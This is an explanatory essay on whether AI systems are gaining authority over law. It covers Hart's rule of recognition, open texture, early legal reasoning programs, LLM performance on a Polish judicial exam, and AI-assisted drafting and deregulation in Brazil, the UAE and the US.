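# Artificial intelligence and authority over law: how machines draft, interpret and apply legal rules

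## How law depends on written text, and what authority over it means

People encounter law mostly as written text. Legislatures pass statutes, agencies issue regulations, companies sign contracts and courts give reasons for their judgments, and when people disagree about their rights, they argue over the wording of these documents. Until recently, only people could write or make sense of such texts. Large language models (LLMs) can now do much of both. These are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word, then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, notes that judges and legislators openly acknowledge using AI to draft opinions and shape statutes. Machines are therefore taking over some of the work through which officials exercise their authority, and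 it is unclear how much of that authority they are also taking over.

Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, expects the authority to follow the work. In January 2026 he told an audience at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos: "If laws are made of words, then AI will take over the legal system." The transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) shows how he got there. Humans, he argued, have always defined themselves by their capacity to think. If thinking means putting words and other language tokens in order, then AI already does it better than many people, and so AI will take over whatever consists of words, including books, religions and law. Reduced to the part about law, the argument runs:

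1. AI systems put words in order better than many people do.
2. Laws are made of words.
3. So AI will take over the legal system.

The third line does not follow from the other two. A professor of tax law may understand the tax code better than any judge in the country, but her reading binds nobody, while a mediocre judge's reading binds the taxpayer in front of him. To get from skill to control, Harari needs the further premise that whoever handles the words best acquires the authority. He never states this about law, but he comes close when he discusses religion. He told the audience that Judaism grants ultimate authority to words in books and that humans have authority in it only because they learn those words, and he asked what happens when the greatest expert on the holy book is an AI. The premise is false as a description of who holds which legal powers. It is harder to say whether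 it is also false in practice, because that depends on what people do with a legal text between its first draft and the last appeal.

### The life of one rule

Suppose that a town council wants to keep cars out of a public park. Its lawyer drafts a by-law (a local rule that a council makes under powers from the national legislature) whose key sentence is "No vehicles in the park." The sentence has no legal force until the councillors enact it by voting for it under the required procedure. The by-law is equally valid whether the lawyer composed the sentence, copied it from a neighbouring town or got it from a chatbot, because the power to make it binding belongs to the councillors.

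Publishing a rule produces copies of it. The council's clerk puts the official version on a website, and somebody orders a sign for the gate. Neither the clerk nor the sign-maker may change the rule. But if the sign reads "No motor vehicles", most cyclists will ride through the gate, because they follow the sign and have never seen the by-law.

Then a resident, call her Ms Reed, wants to know whether she may ride her electric scooter in the park, so someone has to interpret the by-law. The council's solicitor writes a guidance note for the park wardens, and Ms Reed's own lawyer writes her a letter of advice. Both documents give a lawyer's view of what the by-law means, but neither settles the question. A court can settle it once a case comes before it.

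A warden stops Ms Reed, applies the rule to her and writes out a penalty notice. She refuses to pay, so a magistrate hears both sides and signs an order that she pay £60. The by-law gave the warden the power to issue the notice, and the legislation that governs the court gave the magistrate the power to make the order.

Ms Reed appeals. The higher court issues a written judgment that either confirms or quashes the order and gives reasons. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, those reasons may also bind lower courts in later scooter cases, so the text that ends one dispute can become part of the law applied to the next.

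At each of these steps someone writes a text, which can take weeks. At the steps that bind anyone, a person with the necessary authority must also vote, sign or rule, which can take seconds. Harari's argument is about the writing. An LLM can write the by-law, the guidance note and the judgment, but it cannot vote on the council or sit as a judge. A vote or signature can, however, be little more than a formality, as when councillors pass a text that none of them has read.

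### Why some texts count as law

Legislators make law only when they comply with accepted rules about how to make it. This is the view of the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose account of what turns a vote into law is perhaps the most influential today, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*. Hart was arguing against a theory that John Austin set out in the nineteenth century, that laws are the commands of a sovereign whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, objected that this describes a gunman who demands money from a victim, except that the gunman addresses a large number of people who are used to the racket. The theory leaves out the accepted rules that lawmaking requires.

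Hart worked out what those rules are in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). He asked whether a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council was valid. It was, because the council made it under powers, and by a procedure, set out in a minister's order. The order was valid because a statute empowered the minister to make it. The statute was valid because what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule makes that last rule valid. Hart called it the rule of recognition, the test for identifying the rules of a legal system. He thought that asking whether the test itself is valid makes no more sense than asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long. The test exists only because courts and other officials use it.

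The rule of recognition is one of three "secondary" rules, which are rules about other rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* also lists the rule of change, by which a society adds, removes and modifies rules, and the rule of adjudication, by which it decides whether somebody has broken one. In Ms Reed's case, a rule of change let the council make its by-law, a rule of adjudication let the magistrate decide that she had broken it, and both sides relied on the rule of recognition when they agreed that the by-law, unlike the sign at the gate, was the text that mattered.

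On Hart's account, a legal system exists if people generally obey the rules that pass the test for what counts as law, and if officials accept that test as a common public standard, which means they criticise themselves and each other for departing from it. Ordinary people need not accept the test or even know of it, and may obey from fear or inertia. Hart saw that this allows for an extreme case in which only officials understand what makes a rule law. He called such a society "deplorably sheeplike" but thought it would still have a legal system.

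This account cuts both ways for Harari. Good wording is not part of the test. A flawless bill from a machine is not law, and a clumsy one that Parliament has passed is. So skill with words does not bring legal power with it, and the missing premise looks hopeless. But the test is only a practice, and practices drift. Hart himself remarked that legal forms "may silently shift and change", and among the things a rule of recognition can point to he listed the general declarations of specified persons. He wrote nothing there about machines. Suppose, though, that judges came to treat the output of a particular model as settling what a statute means, and rebuked colleagues who departed from it. An observer who followed Hart would have to report that the model's output had become a source of law in that country, though no legislature had voted for it. (Whether people would owe such law any respect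 is a separate matter. Avery's worry is that the practices which give law its authority may be bound up with human participation, so that the same words from a machine would not be law in the same sense.)

### Open texture, rules and standards

Hart used the rule "No vehicles in the park" in the 1958 article to show the limits of general words. The rule plainly keeps out an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. General words need a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with them, but around that core is what Hart called a penumbra of things that share some features with the standard case and lack others. Ms Reed's scooter, which has a motor and wheels but weighs less than she does, is in the penumbra. New inventions keep adding to it. Philosophers of law call this property of legal language open texture. The term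 is associated with *The Concept of Law*, and Bix (1991) traces the idea behind it to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein.

Hart argued that deduction cannot settle cases in the penumbra. The word "vehicle" doesn't determine whether the scooter is one for the purposes of this rule, so, in his words, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". The decision can still be reasoned. But he thought its soundness depends on some idea of what the law ought to be, and people who speak the language equally well may disagree about that.

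The American jurist Lon Fuller thought that Hart had conceded too little. In his reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined a truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that we cannot tell whether the rule keeps it out without asking what the rule is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller would presumably have objected little to the penumbra. His target was the core, the idea that language alone settles some cases. As Schauer sums up Fuller's view, the language of a rule could never by itself determine any legal outcome.

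On Hart's view, the words of a law settle some cases and the rest require a decision, while on Fuller's every case requires one. Both views mean that Harari's second line needs qualifying, and he half concedes this. In the same talk he described a tension between the letter and the spirit of the law that exists in every legal system, and predicted that it would become a tension between humans and AIs. That prediction seems too neat, because people write at length about the purposes of laws, models learn from those writings, and a model can argue that the memorial truck should stay. The problem is calling a machine "better" at applying the law, which implies that there is a right answer to find. The by-law gives one for a car, but for the scooter there may be only a choice that somebody has to make and defend.

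Drafters can decide how many such choices to leave open. A rule, in the narrow sense that lawyers contrast with a standard, fixes the outcome in advance. If the speed limit is 30 miles an hour, a driver doing 41 has broken it whatever the state of the road. A standard leaves the outcome to judgement. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and somebody decides afterwards whether a particular driver did so in the conditions at the time. The council could have written a standard too, such as a ban on using the park in ways that unreasonably endanger or disturb others. This would have let in the ambulance that comes for an injured jogger without difficulty, whereas letting it in under "no vehicles" takes some argument. But under the standard, Ms Reed could not have known beforehand whether she would be breaking the law. The difference between rules and standards is one of degree, since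 a rule about vehicles has doubtful cases and a standard of reasonable care has clear ones, such as driving blindfolded.

Where authority is concerned, rules and standards differ mostly in when the decisions are made. The people who write a speed limit have made most of the decisions by the time they publish it, while a standard such as reasonable care leaves most of them for later, one driver at a time. A machine that drafts a rule therefore influences the law early and openly, in a text that councillors can read before they vote. When a machine helps to apply a standard, its influence is spread across thousands of separate decisions, each of which perhaps two or three people will ever look at.

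### Formal and de facto authority

A judge has to decide whether a landlord may evict a tenant. She gives the file to an LLM and asks for a draft. The model returns an order that the tenant leave within fourteen days, with a page of reasons. The judge has thirty more files to get through, so she signs the order without reading it, and nobody else checks it. The case is invented, but everything in it is possible with current technology.

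Formal authority is the power, granted by law, to make a binding rule or decision. The judge held all of it, because the order is binding by virtue of her signature and the tenant must leave unless he gets it overturned. De facto authority is the position of a source whose output people follow in practice without independent judgement, whether or not the law grants it any power. The model held this kind of authority, since the tenant would have stayed if its draft had let him. Philosophers of law have long distinguished the right to make law from mere influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a legislator as someone with authority to make laws and "not merely someone with great social power". The signed order shows that the two kinds of authority behind a single document can lie with different parties without any sign of this in the text. The tenant may have grounds for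 appeal if the judge didn't exercise her own judgement, but he would first have to find out that she hadn't.

A judge can use a machine's words without giving it authority over the law. In September 2023 Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, described asking ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and putting the result into a judgment. Avery quotes his explanation that he already knew the answer, because he had been about to write a paragraph saying the same thing. He could tell whether the paragraph was right and would presumably have discarded it if it was wrong, so the authority stayed with him. Other judges may read a machine's text with any degree of care between that of Birss and that of the judge with thirty files.

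De facto authority is not unique to machines. The sign at the park gate had some, and so does a law clerk whose drafts a tired judge always signs. These cases count against Harari's missing premise, because visitors followed the sign since it was there and checking the by-law was a nuisance, not because it was well written. Similarly, a model's drafts can become a judge's decisions even if the model handles legal words no better than she does. The drafts only need to look adequate and take more time to check than she has.

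The errors she might miss depend on how the draft was produced. An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts existing text well, then adjust them further so that it gives useful answers. This procedure does not by itself look anything up. Legal citations have a very regular form (two parties, a volume, a page, a year), so a model can produce one that looks right in every detail although no such case exists. This is usually called hallucination, which means model output that states something false as fact. Developers can make it rarer by connecting the model to a search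 engine or a database of cases, but the model may still misreport what a real case decided, in a sentence that reads as smoothly as the true ones around it.

Some writers think this kind of description underestimates the technology. *Naturalizing Jurisprudence After AI* (2024) argues that calling LLMs probabilistic systems that match patterns in text understates their significance. Harari answered people who call AI a glorified autocomplete by asking his audience to watch the next word pop up in their own minds and say where it came from. They may be right, but legal systems rely on other people being able to check a judge's words afterwards against the statute book, the evidence and earlier cases, and on somebody having the power to set the decision aside. They have never relied on knowing where the judge's words come from. Harari seems to want something similar for AI. *Live from Davos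 2026* (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, 2026) reports that he told another panel at the same meeting that more intelligence does not mean less delusion, and called for a "correction mechanism" in case things go wrong. Courts of appeal are one such mechanism, as long as somebody in them reads the case file.

### What Harari's conclusion would require

Machines that are skilled with words could gain control of a legal system openly, through legislation. A legislature could enact that a certain system's output is the legal decision, or it could recognise AIs as legal persons, the question Harari put to the leaders at Davos. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to become producers and enforcers of law as they take over writing, interpreting and administering it. On this route, Harari's conclusion depends on a political decision, which does not follow from the fact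 that laws consist of words.

The other route is through practice, without anyone deciding to take it. Officials would keep all their present powers but stop using their own judgement when they exercise them. This would amount to a takeover only if four conditions held at once. First, the machines' drafts would have to be good enough, or look good enough, for officials to accept them in doubtful cases as well as easy ones, because deciding a doubtful case means deciding what the law will be. Second, officials would have to rely on machines in this way at every stage of making, interpreting and applying a rule. If the magistrate signs whatever the model writes but the appeal judges still read the papers, Ms Reed can get a human decision by appealing, and the judges' reasons will bind the magistrate in later cases. Third, ordinary people would have to go on obeying the law, which on Hart's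 account they may do without knowing how it was made. Fourth, officials would have to be unable or unwilling to take the work back, whether because they had lost the skill or because there were more cases than people could read. If a court could still return to deciding cases itself, it would only have lent its authority to the machine.

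## How computers reason about legal rules

An official will rely on a machine's draft in a doubtful case only if the draft is good or appears to be. How good it can be depends on the method the machine uses to get from the law and the facts to an answer. Programmers have tried four main methods: writing statutes out as logic, comparing a dispute with past cases, forecasting what courts will do, and giving an LLM the relevant documents to read. LLMs are a recent addition, but Kolt traces efforts to apply AI to legal reasoning back to at least the early 1970s. The older programs are simple enough to follow by hand, which makes it easier to see where an LLM does better and where its work is harder to check.

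### A statute as a logic program

In July and August 1983, a student named Fariba Sadri translated most of the *British Nationality Act 1981* into logic without a lawyer's help. Her research group at Imperial College London chose the Act partly because it had come into force that January and had no case law yet. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result, about 500 rules in a form suited to Prolog, a logic-based programming language.

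Section 1(1) of the Act deals with citizenship by birth. Slightly simplified, the encoding has three rules:

- A person is a British citizen if the birth took place in the United Kingdom, on or after 1 January 1983, and the person had a qualifying parent that day.
- A parent qualifies by being a British citizen on the day of the birth.
- A parent also qualifies by being settled in the United Kingdom on that day.

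In the session that Sergot and colleagues print, the user then asks whether a person named Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The software works backwards from the conclusion. To establish each condition in the first rule, it looks for a further rule, does a calculation or asks the user. The user types that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, which satisfies the first two conditions, and that his father is William. William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right to live in Britain on 31 December 1982. Under another rule, taken from section 11, such people became British citizens the next day, so Peter had a qualifying parent. Once the user confirms that Peter never renounced or lost his citizenship, the software reports that he is a citizen under section 1(1). If the user types "how", it lists the rules and facts that led to this conclusion, and anyone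 with a copy of the Act can check them.

Now suppose that neither of Peter's parents was British, but that his mother had moved to Britain for work some years earlier and stayed. His citizenship then depends on whether she was "settled". Section 50 of the *British Nationality Act 1981* requires that she was ordinarily resident in the country and that immigration law put no "restriction on the period" of her stay. The program can replace "settled" with these conditions, and keep replacing conditions with simpler ones, but eventually it reaches terms that no rule defines, and the user has to answer yes or no.

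The Court of Appeal had to answer that question for a real family in *Roehrig v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024). Antoine Roehrig was born in the UK on 20 October 2000. His French mother had lived there since 1995, when she came as a worker under European Union law, and she could stay for as long as she kept a qualifying status. The Home Office had for years treated the children of such parents as citizens. It then decided that it had misread the Act and stopped doing so for children born after 2 October 2000, so two decades later Roehrig could not get a passport. His lawyers argued that a restriction on a period means a time limit, and a judge in Bermuda had once read the same phrase that way. Lady Justice Macur disagreed, following an earlier decision that a man admitted to Britain only for as long as he worked at the Sri Lankan High Commission was under such a restriction.

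Nobody in the case disputed the facts, but even with all of them entered, Sadri's program would still have required the user to say whether Roehrig's mother was subject to a restriction on the period of her stay, which was what the lawyers were arguing about. Sergot and colleagues understood this limit and stressed that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning in general. Where the Act uses a vague term, the simplest treatment they describe is to assume that the term applies and print a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Hart said that somebody must take responsibility for deciding cases in the penumbra, and a logic program at least shows where such a decision is needed.

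Mistakes in the translation are more dangerous, because the program still runs. Section 1(2) presumes that a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A natural way to encode this is to make the baby a citizen unless it was not born to a qualifying parent. But Prolog treats a statement as false whenever it cannot prove it. If nobody knows who the parents are, Prolog cannot prove that either of them qualified, so it treats the contrary as shown and denies citizenship to a child the section was meant to protect. Sergot and colleagues noticed this and rewrote the rule so that the program checks the parents' status only after both have been identified.

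A correct translation can also go out of date. Under the Act as Sadri read it, a man was the father only of his legitimate children. Since July 2006 the definition has also covered an unmarried man who proves paternity in the prescribed way. Her rules would therefore give the wrong answer for a baby born in London today to an unmarried British father and a mother on a student visa.

### Rules as code

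Governments have since taken up the idea under the name "rules as code", publishing legal rules in a form that a computer can execute. OpenFisca, an open-source platform that began in France, holds tax and benefit rules as Python formulas. The user enters a household's details and a date, and the software calculates what the household owes or can claim. It stores rates and thresholds with the dates on which they applied, which partly addresses the problem of coded rules going out of date. Catala, a language that researchers at the French institute Inria designed for tax and benefit law, addresses errors in translating law into code. The programmer writes the code for each article directly beneath its text, so that a lawyer can compare the two line by line. The language also has built-in support for general rules with exceptions, because drafters usually write statutes that way.

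With either system, someone still has to make the same choice Macur had to make about what "settled" means before writing the formula, which then applies that reading to everyone. Had the Home Office coded its earlier reading, the program would have given thousands of families the same definite answer, and they would have had less reason to suspect that the reading was open to dispute.

With an LLM, a developer can paste in a statute, ask for code and have a draft in seconds. The abandoned baby example shows why this needs care. A draft can run, pass tests on ordinary families and still reverse the law for a rare case, so an error rate measured on common cases will be too low. It may be safest to have people write the rule and use the LLM only to read the facts.

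Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tried something close to this on disputes over Polish government contracts. To check whether a company had appealed in time, an LLM picked out the relevant dates and the length of the time limit from a description of the case, and ordinary code then calculated the deadline. In a test on 101 cases, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found the right starting date in 97% of them. The LLMs worked out the appeal fee themselves, using a simplified regulation written partly as code (for supplies, 7,500 zlotys if the notice appeared in the national bulletin and 15,000 otherwise). GPT-4.1 was right in 96% of cases, and the three other models were right in 94% or 95%. That is impressive for a first draft that a clerk will check, but one wrong fee in 25 would be unacceptable in a system that sends out demands for payment by itself.

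### Arguing from past cases

Often there is no precise rule to encode, so lawyers argue that their client's dispute resembles an earlier one in which someone in the client's position won. Kevin Ashley built a program called HYPO to reproduce this kind of argument, and his book about it, *Modeling Legal Argument* (1990), is among the works Kolt lists as seminal. HYPO takes a description of a new trade secret dispute and a library of decided cases, each recorded as a set of factors that tend to help one side or the other. Ashley called these factors dimensions because many come in degrees. For example, a company may have revealed its secret to two outsiders or to two hundred.

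In an invented dispute, an engineer leaves a glue maker and gives its recipe to a rival, and the maker sues the rival. The library holds two earlier cases about other recipes.

| Factor | Side it helps | New dispute | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer had promised secrecy | Maker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The maker had shown customers the recipe | Rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The maker kept the recipe in a locked laboratory | Maker | No | Yes | No |
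| A chemist could work out the recipe from the product | Rival | No | No | Yes |
| Winner | | Undecided | Maker | Rival |

The program looks for the cases that share the most factors with the new dispute, here A and B, which share two each. It then sets out a three-step argument. The maker cites case A, in which the maker won although customers had seen the recipe. The rival replies that the recipe in A was under lock and key, and cites case B, in which the rival won despite the promise of secrecy. The maker answers that in B any chemist could have worked out the recipe, which is impossible here. HYPO can also test a position by varying the facts, for instance by raising the number of customers who saw the recipe, and it is named after these hypothetical cases.

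HYPO produces arguments and the cases that support them, but no verdict. A judge would still have to decide whether the missing lock matters more than the difficulty of copying the glue. The method also requires a great deal of human reading, because someone has to go through each judgment and record which factors were present, using a list that the designers fixed in advance. If the list had no entry for the fact that the engineer memorized the recipe and copied nothing, HYPO could not use that fact, even if it turned out to matter.

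### Forecasting what a court will do

A forecasting model learns from a large number of past cases and their outcomes, without a list of legally relevant factors. Training adjusts the weight given to particular words or other features until the model's predictions match the known results. For a new case, it returns a probability. Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues did this in 2016 with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and their model predicted the right outcome 79% of the time on average. But the text came from the published judgments, so the Court's account of the facts may already have favoured the result. In 2020 Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling showed that a forecast can contain very little law. Their model used only the judges' surnames and was right in about 65% of cases.

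A lawyer deciding whether to settle a claim may find a forecast like that useful, but a judge could not give her colleagues' surnames as grounds for a decision. She could not properly use a better forecast as grounds either, for a reason that goes back to an old dispute about what law is. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that what lawyers call the law is a prediction of what the courts will do. Hart replied that this makes no sense from the judge's position, because a judge who treats a rule as binding uses it to guide and justify her decision rather than to predict her own behaviour.

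Suppose that the magistrate in Ms Reed's scooter case learns from a model that 80% of magistrates would fine her. This forecast is information about how other magistrates tend to decide. It is information about the by-law only through their decisions, and if they had also followed the forecast, it would provide none at all. Ms Reed would also have no legal argument to dispute, such as a particular reading of "vehicle".

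A forecast can be accurate but legally wrong. In early September 2000, the correct prediction was that the Home Office would treat a French worker's newborn child as a citizen. But on the reasoning the Court of Appeal later adopted, the Home Office was probably misapplying the Act.

### Language models with documents to read

An LLM can do a bit of everything described so far. It can apply a statute, compare cases and guess an outcome without anyone encoding anything first. Its weakness is hallucination, and the usual remedy is retrieval. Software splits statutes and judgments into short passages, and a second model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The second model does the same with the user's question. The software then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, often combining this with a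 plain keyword search, and adds them to the text that the LLM works from. An agent is an LLM running in a loop with access to tools, so it can also choose its own searches, open a statute, run a calculation and search again if the results seem inadequate. The search may still fetch the wrong passages, or the LLM may misuse the right ones.

Many well-known measurements were made on earlier generations of models. In 2023, GPT-4 scored higher than the average human candidate on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, although a later re-evaluation under stricter scaling placed it nearer the middle. LegalBench, an expert-curated collection of legal tasks, dates from the same year. Karp and colleagues report that in 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that used retrieval, and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Those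 results showed that retrieval does not eliminate hallucination, but they are weak evidence about the products on sale now.

Karp and colleagues set a harder test in 2025, when they entered three models for the exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller open model trained mainly on Polish text. Human candidates must already be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience. The exam has a knowledge test of 50 multiple-choice questions and a written case, in which candidates have two hours to write a reasoned judgment. To pass the written part, they need 50 points out of 100 and must make no fundamental errors. Human candidates also face an interview, which the researchers left out. The researchers did not see the questions beforehand,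 worked under the same time limits as the human candidates and submitted the output of a single run. The official examiners marked the answers.

| Model | Knowledge test | Written case, marked by the examiners | Written case, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8 | 85 |

Claude's result in the knowledge test is misleading because limits on how fast the researchers could send it requests let it answer only 30 of the 50 questions in the hour. It got 20 of those right. The other two scores are respectable, but the examiners were unimpressed and suspected that a person with the statutes open would have answered everything correctly. The search system seems to have been part of the problem. The researchers had chosen an elaborate one to fetch court decisions and commentary because it did best on past papers.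 There it raised GPT-4.1's score from 78% without documents to 88%, but on the 2025 paper it added only two points. A simpler search through the statutes alone, which also used the wording of the possible answers, scored 84% when the researchers tried it afterwards. The examiners said that most of the questions were based on the statutes, so the extra court decisions may have hindered the model.

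In the written case, a public body had rejected a company's bid because a document was incomplete. The correct ruling was to uphold the company's appeal, because the body should first have asked it for the missing material. All three models scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. Claude cited articles that do not exist and misread the provision on supplementing documents, which was central to the case. GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem that the facts did not raise and supported its analysis with irrelevant precedents. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal had been filed. Claude's ruling was largely correct and might have passed a test of outcomes alone, but the examiners were marking the reasons and gave it 23 of the 90 points for substance.

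The researchers trace some of these errors to the search, which matched passages by vocabulary and so brought in provisions from quite different statutes that used similar words. HYPO compares cases by factors that matter in law, but only those that somebody has recorded. A system that used an LLM to record the factors in each judgment, and then searched by those factors, might combine the strengths of both approaches. The models were very good at simpler reading tasks. In the test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 averaged more than 98% accuracy at extracting formal details such as dates, fees and whether the right people had received notice.

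One written case is not enough to support Karp and colleagues' conclusion that LLMs "remain fundamentally incapable of replacing a human judge". The examiners knew that machines had written the answers, though they denied that this affected their marking. The models had no special training in Polish law, and the researchers admit that they should have worked with more lawyers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each released several stronger generations of models since, and an agent that can look up statutes ought to notice when an article does not exist. The older models' marks don't show how such an agent would handle the provision on missing documents.

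The last column of the table is more troubling for the idea of using one model to check another. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the official marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark the three judgments. It gave each judgment 28 points out of 30 for legal provisions, while the examiners had given each zero, and it put the best and worst judgments only five points apart. The examiners said GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

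## Drafting legislation and regulations with AI

The Polish examiners could find fault with a judgment written by a machine because the case had a correct outcome and they could check the reasons against the statutes. A draft law is harder to assess because its drafters are still deciding what the rule should be. A clause can be clear, cite only real provisions and be consistent with every statute in force, yet still commit a town to something that nobody there chose.

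### Choices inside the wording

The council's park by-law, "No vehicles in the park," starts as a grievance. Turning a grievance into a by-law takes roughly seven steps, and a model can help with all but the last.

| Step | What happens | A choice that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Find the problem | The council's lawyer searches two years of complaints | Searching for "car" leaves out complaints about scooters |
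| Survey existing law | She looks for rules that already cover the park | She treats an overlapping rule as redundant |
| Choose a policy | She compares a ban, a speed limit and a locked gate | Councillors hear only about the options she compared |
| Write the text | She defines "vehicle" and lists exceptions | An exception depends on somebody's permission |
| Justify it | She writes a report for the councillors | The report covers accidents but not the cost of a ban |
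| Consult | She publishes the draft and summarises the replies | Forty objections from cyclists become one line |
| Adopt | The councillors vote | Some of them vote without reading the text |

Choices are hardest to spot in the text itself, because legal phrasing looks like a technical matter. Suppose the councillors have agreed to keep cars out of the park and let disabled visitors in, and the lawyer asks a model to put that into legal language. It returns: "No person shall bring a vehicle into the park, save that the council may issue a permit for a mobility vehicle." This reads like any other by-law, but nobody had decided that disabled visitors should need permits. And because the clause uses "may" rather than "must", the council might be able to turn down someone who cannot walk. A human drafter could have copied the same clause out of habit, but the councillors could at least ask her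 whether she had meant it, and she would have some idea.

### From one ordinance to a whole statute book

The first enacted law known to be written by an AI system is an ordinance about replacing water meters. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, turned to ChatGPT for help finding and wording ideas. His colleagues passed the ordinance unanimously, and he did not tell them before the vote that ChatGPT had written it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders recount the case in *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, a 2025 essay on the blog Schneier on Security. They approve of politicians using AI in this way but think Rosário should have disclosed it.

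Disclosure would not have changed the ordinance's validity, but it would have affected how the councillors read it. Whoever drafts a law on this subject has to decide whether to specify who pays for a new meter, how soon the city must install it and what the household owes for water in the meantime. Councillors will probably read the text less closely if they believe a colleague has thought these points through than if they know a chatbot wrote it.

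Other politicians have since introduced bills that they advertise as AI-drafted. Schneier and Sanders think they do this largely to get attention. Less visible uses are probably more important. Legislatures are adopting AI tools for research, drafting and translation, and the French government has trained its own model to help with legislative tasks. In Ohio, officials began using AI to revise the state's administrative code in 2020. Jon Husted, then the lieutenant governor, claims that this eliminated 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. Checking whether any of the deleted passages had protected anyone would require reading them.

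On 14 April 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced a plan to apply AI to all of the country's law and a new cabinet unit to run it, the Regulatory Intelligence Office. According to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), the office would build a database of laws, court judgments and government services, track how laws affect society and have AI suggest changes. Officials expected this to speed up the legislative cycle by up to 70%. A month later, in *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), the cabinet's secretariat spoke of shortening the cycle from months to weeks and said that human legislators would still approve and issue every regulation.

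The UAE government explained what it meant by human control in a white paper launched at Davos in January 2026. The secretariat wrote it with the consultancy PwC and Presight, an Emirati AI company. The paper proposes a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's laws and how they operate, which would detect gaps, propose amendments and simulate their effects. AI is to assist legislators without replacing them, and humans are to decide "at every critical point from data to decision" (UAE Government, 2026). The government had announced the project as a way to make laws faster, but one of the paper's principles ranks coherence and clarity above "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*.

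How much control this leaves with people depends on which points count as critical. An official who approves or rejects each proposed amendment has considerable control, but if the software also selects which gaps to report, she never considers the ones it omits. Schneier and Sanders worry more about who will direct the software. The UAE is a federation of monarchies without direct elections of legislators, and Schneier and Sanders expect AI to give its hereditary rulers new tools to enact and enforce the policies they already prefer.

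Nineteen months after the announcement, the government was still developing the system, according to Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general. In a speech reported in the newspaper Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (20 November 2026), she said the government hoped to open it to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027. The 70% figure was still a target. The article mentions no law drafted with the system.

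### Deregulation by spreadsheet

The most ambitious American plan was to use AI to remove regulations. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a proposal by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk. According to PYMNTS's *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory ‘Delete’ List*, which summarises the report, an AI tool would search about 200,000 federal regulations for those that the law no longer required. DOGE aimed to halve the total before the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration, in January 2026. Government Executive (2025) explains that officials generally have to write a new regulation to repeal an old one, which typically takes a year. DOGE therefore wanted the tool to write these new regulations too.

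That summer DOGE pitched a tool called SweetREX to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of slides and instructions that the department released under freedom of information law, lays out the procedure:

1. A model reads each section of the regulations and fills in a row of a spreadsheet, stating whether a statute requires the section and which clauses could go.
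2. Staff mark each finding "agree", "disagree" or "exclude" and explain any disagreement.
3. Software turns the spreadsheet into a draft proposal for public comment, and into a fast-track version for changes that nobody is likely to oppose.
4. Once the public has commented, software groups the comments by argument. Staff select the arguments they want in the final rule, and a draft of it arrives by email within minutes.

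DOGE promised a 93% saving in time and assured staff that they would make all the decisions. Formally they would have, but the instructions made it easier to delete a section than to keep it. Deletion was "the default case". An employee who wanted to keep a section against the model's advice had to write three or four sentences on why it was essential, while deleting a section that the model would have kept took only about one sentence. With hundreds of rows to get through and a deadline, many people would presumably object only in the worst cases.

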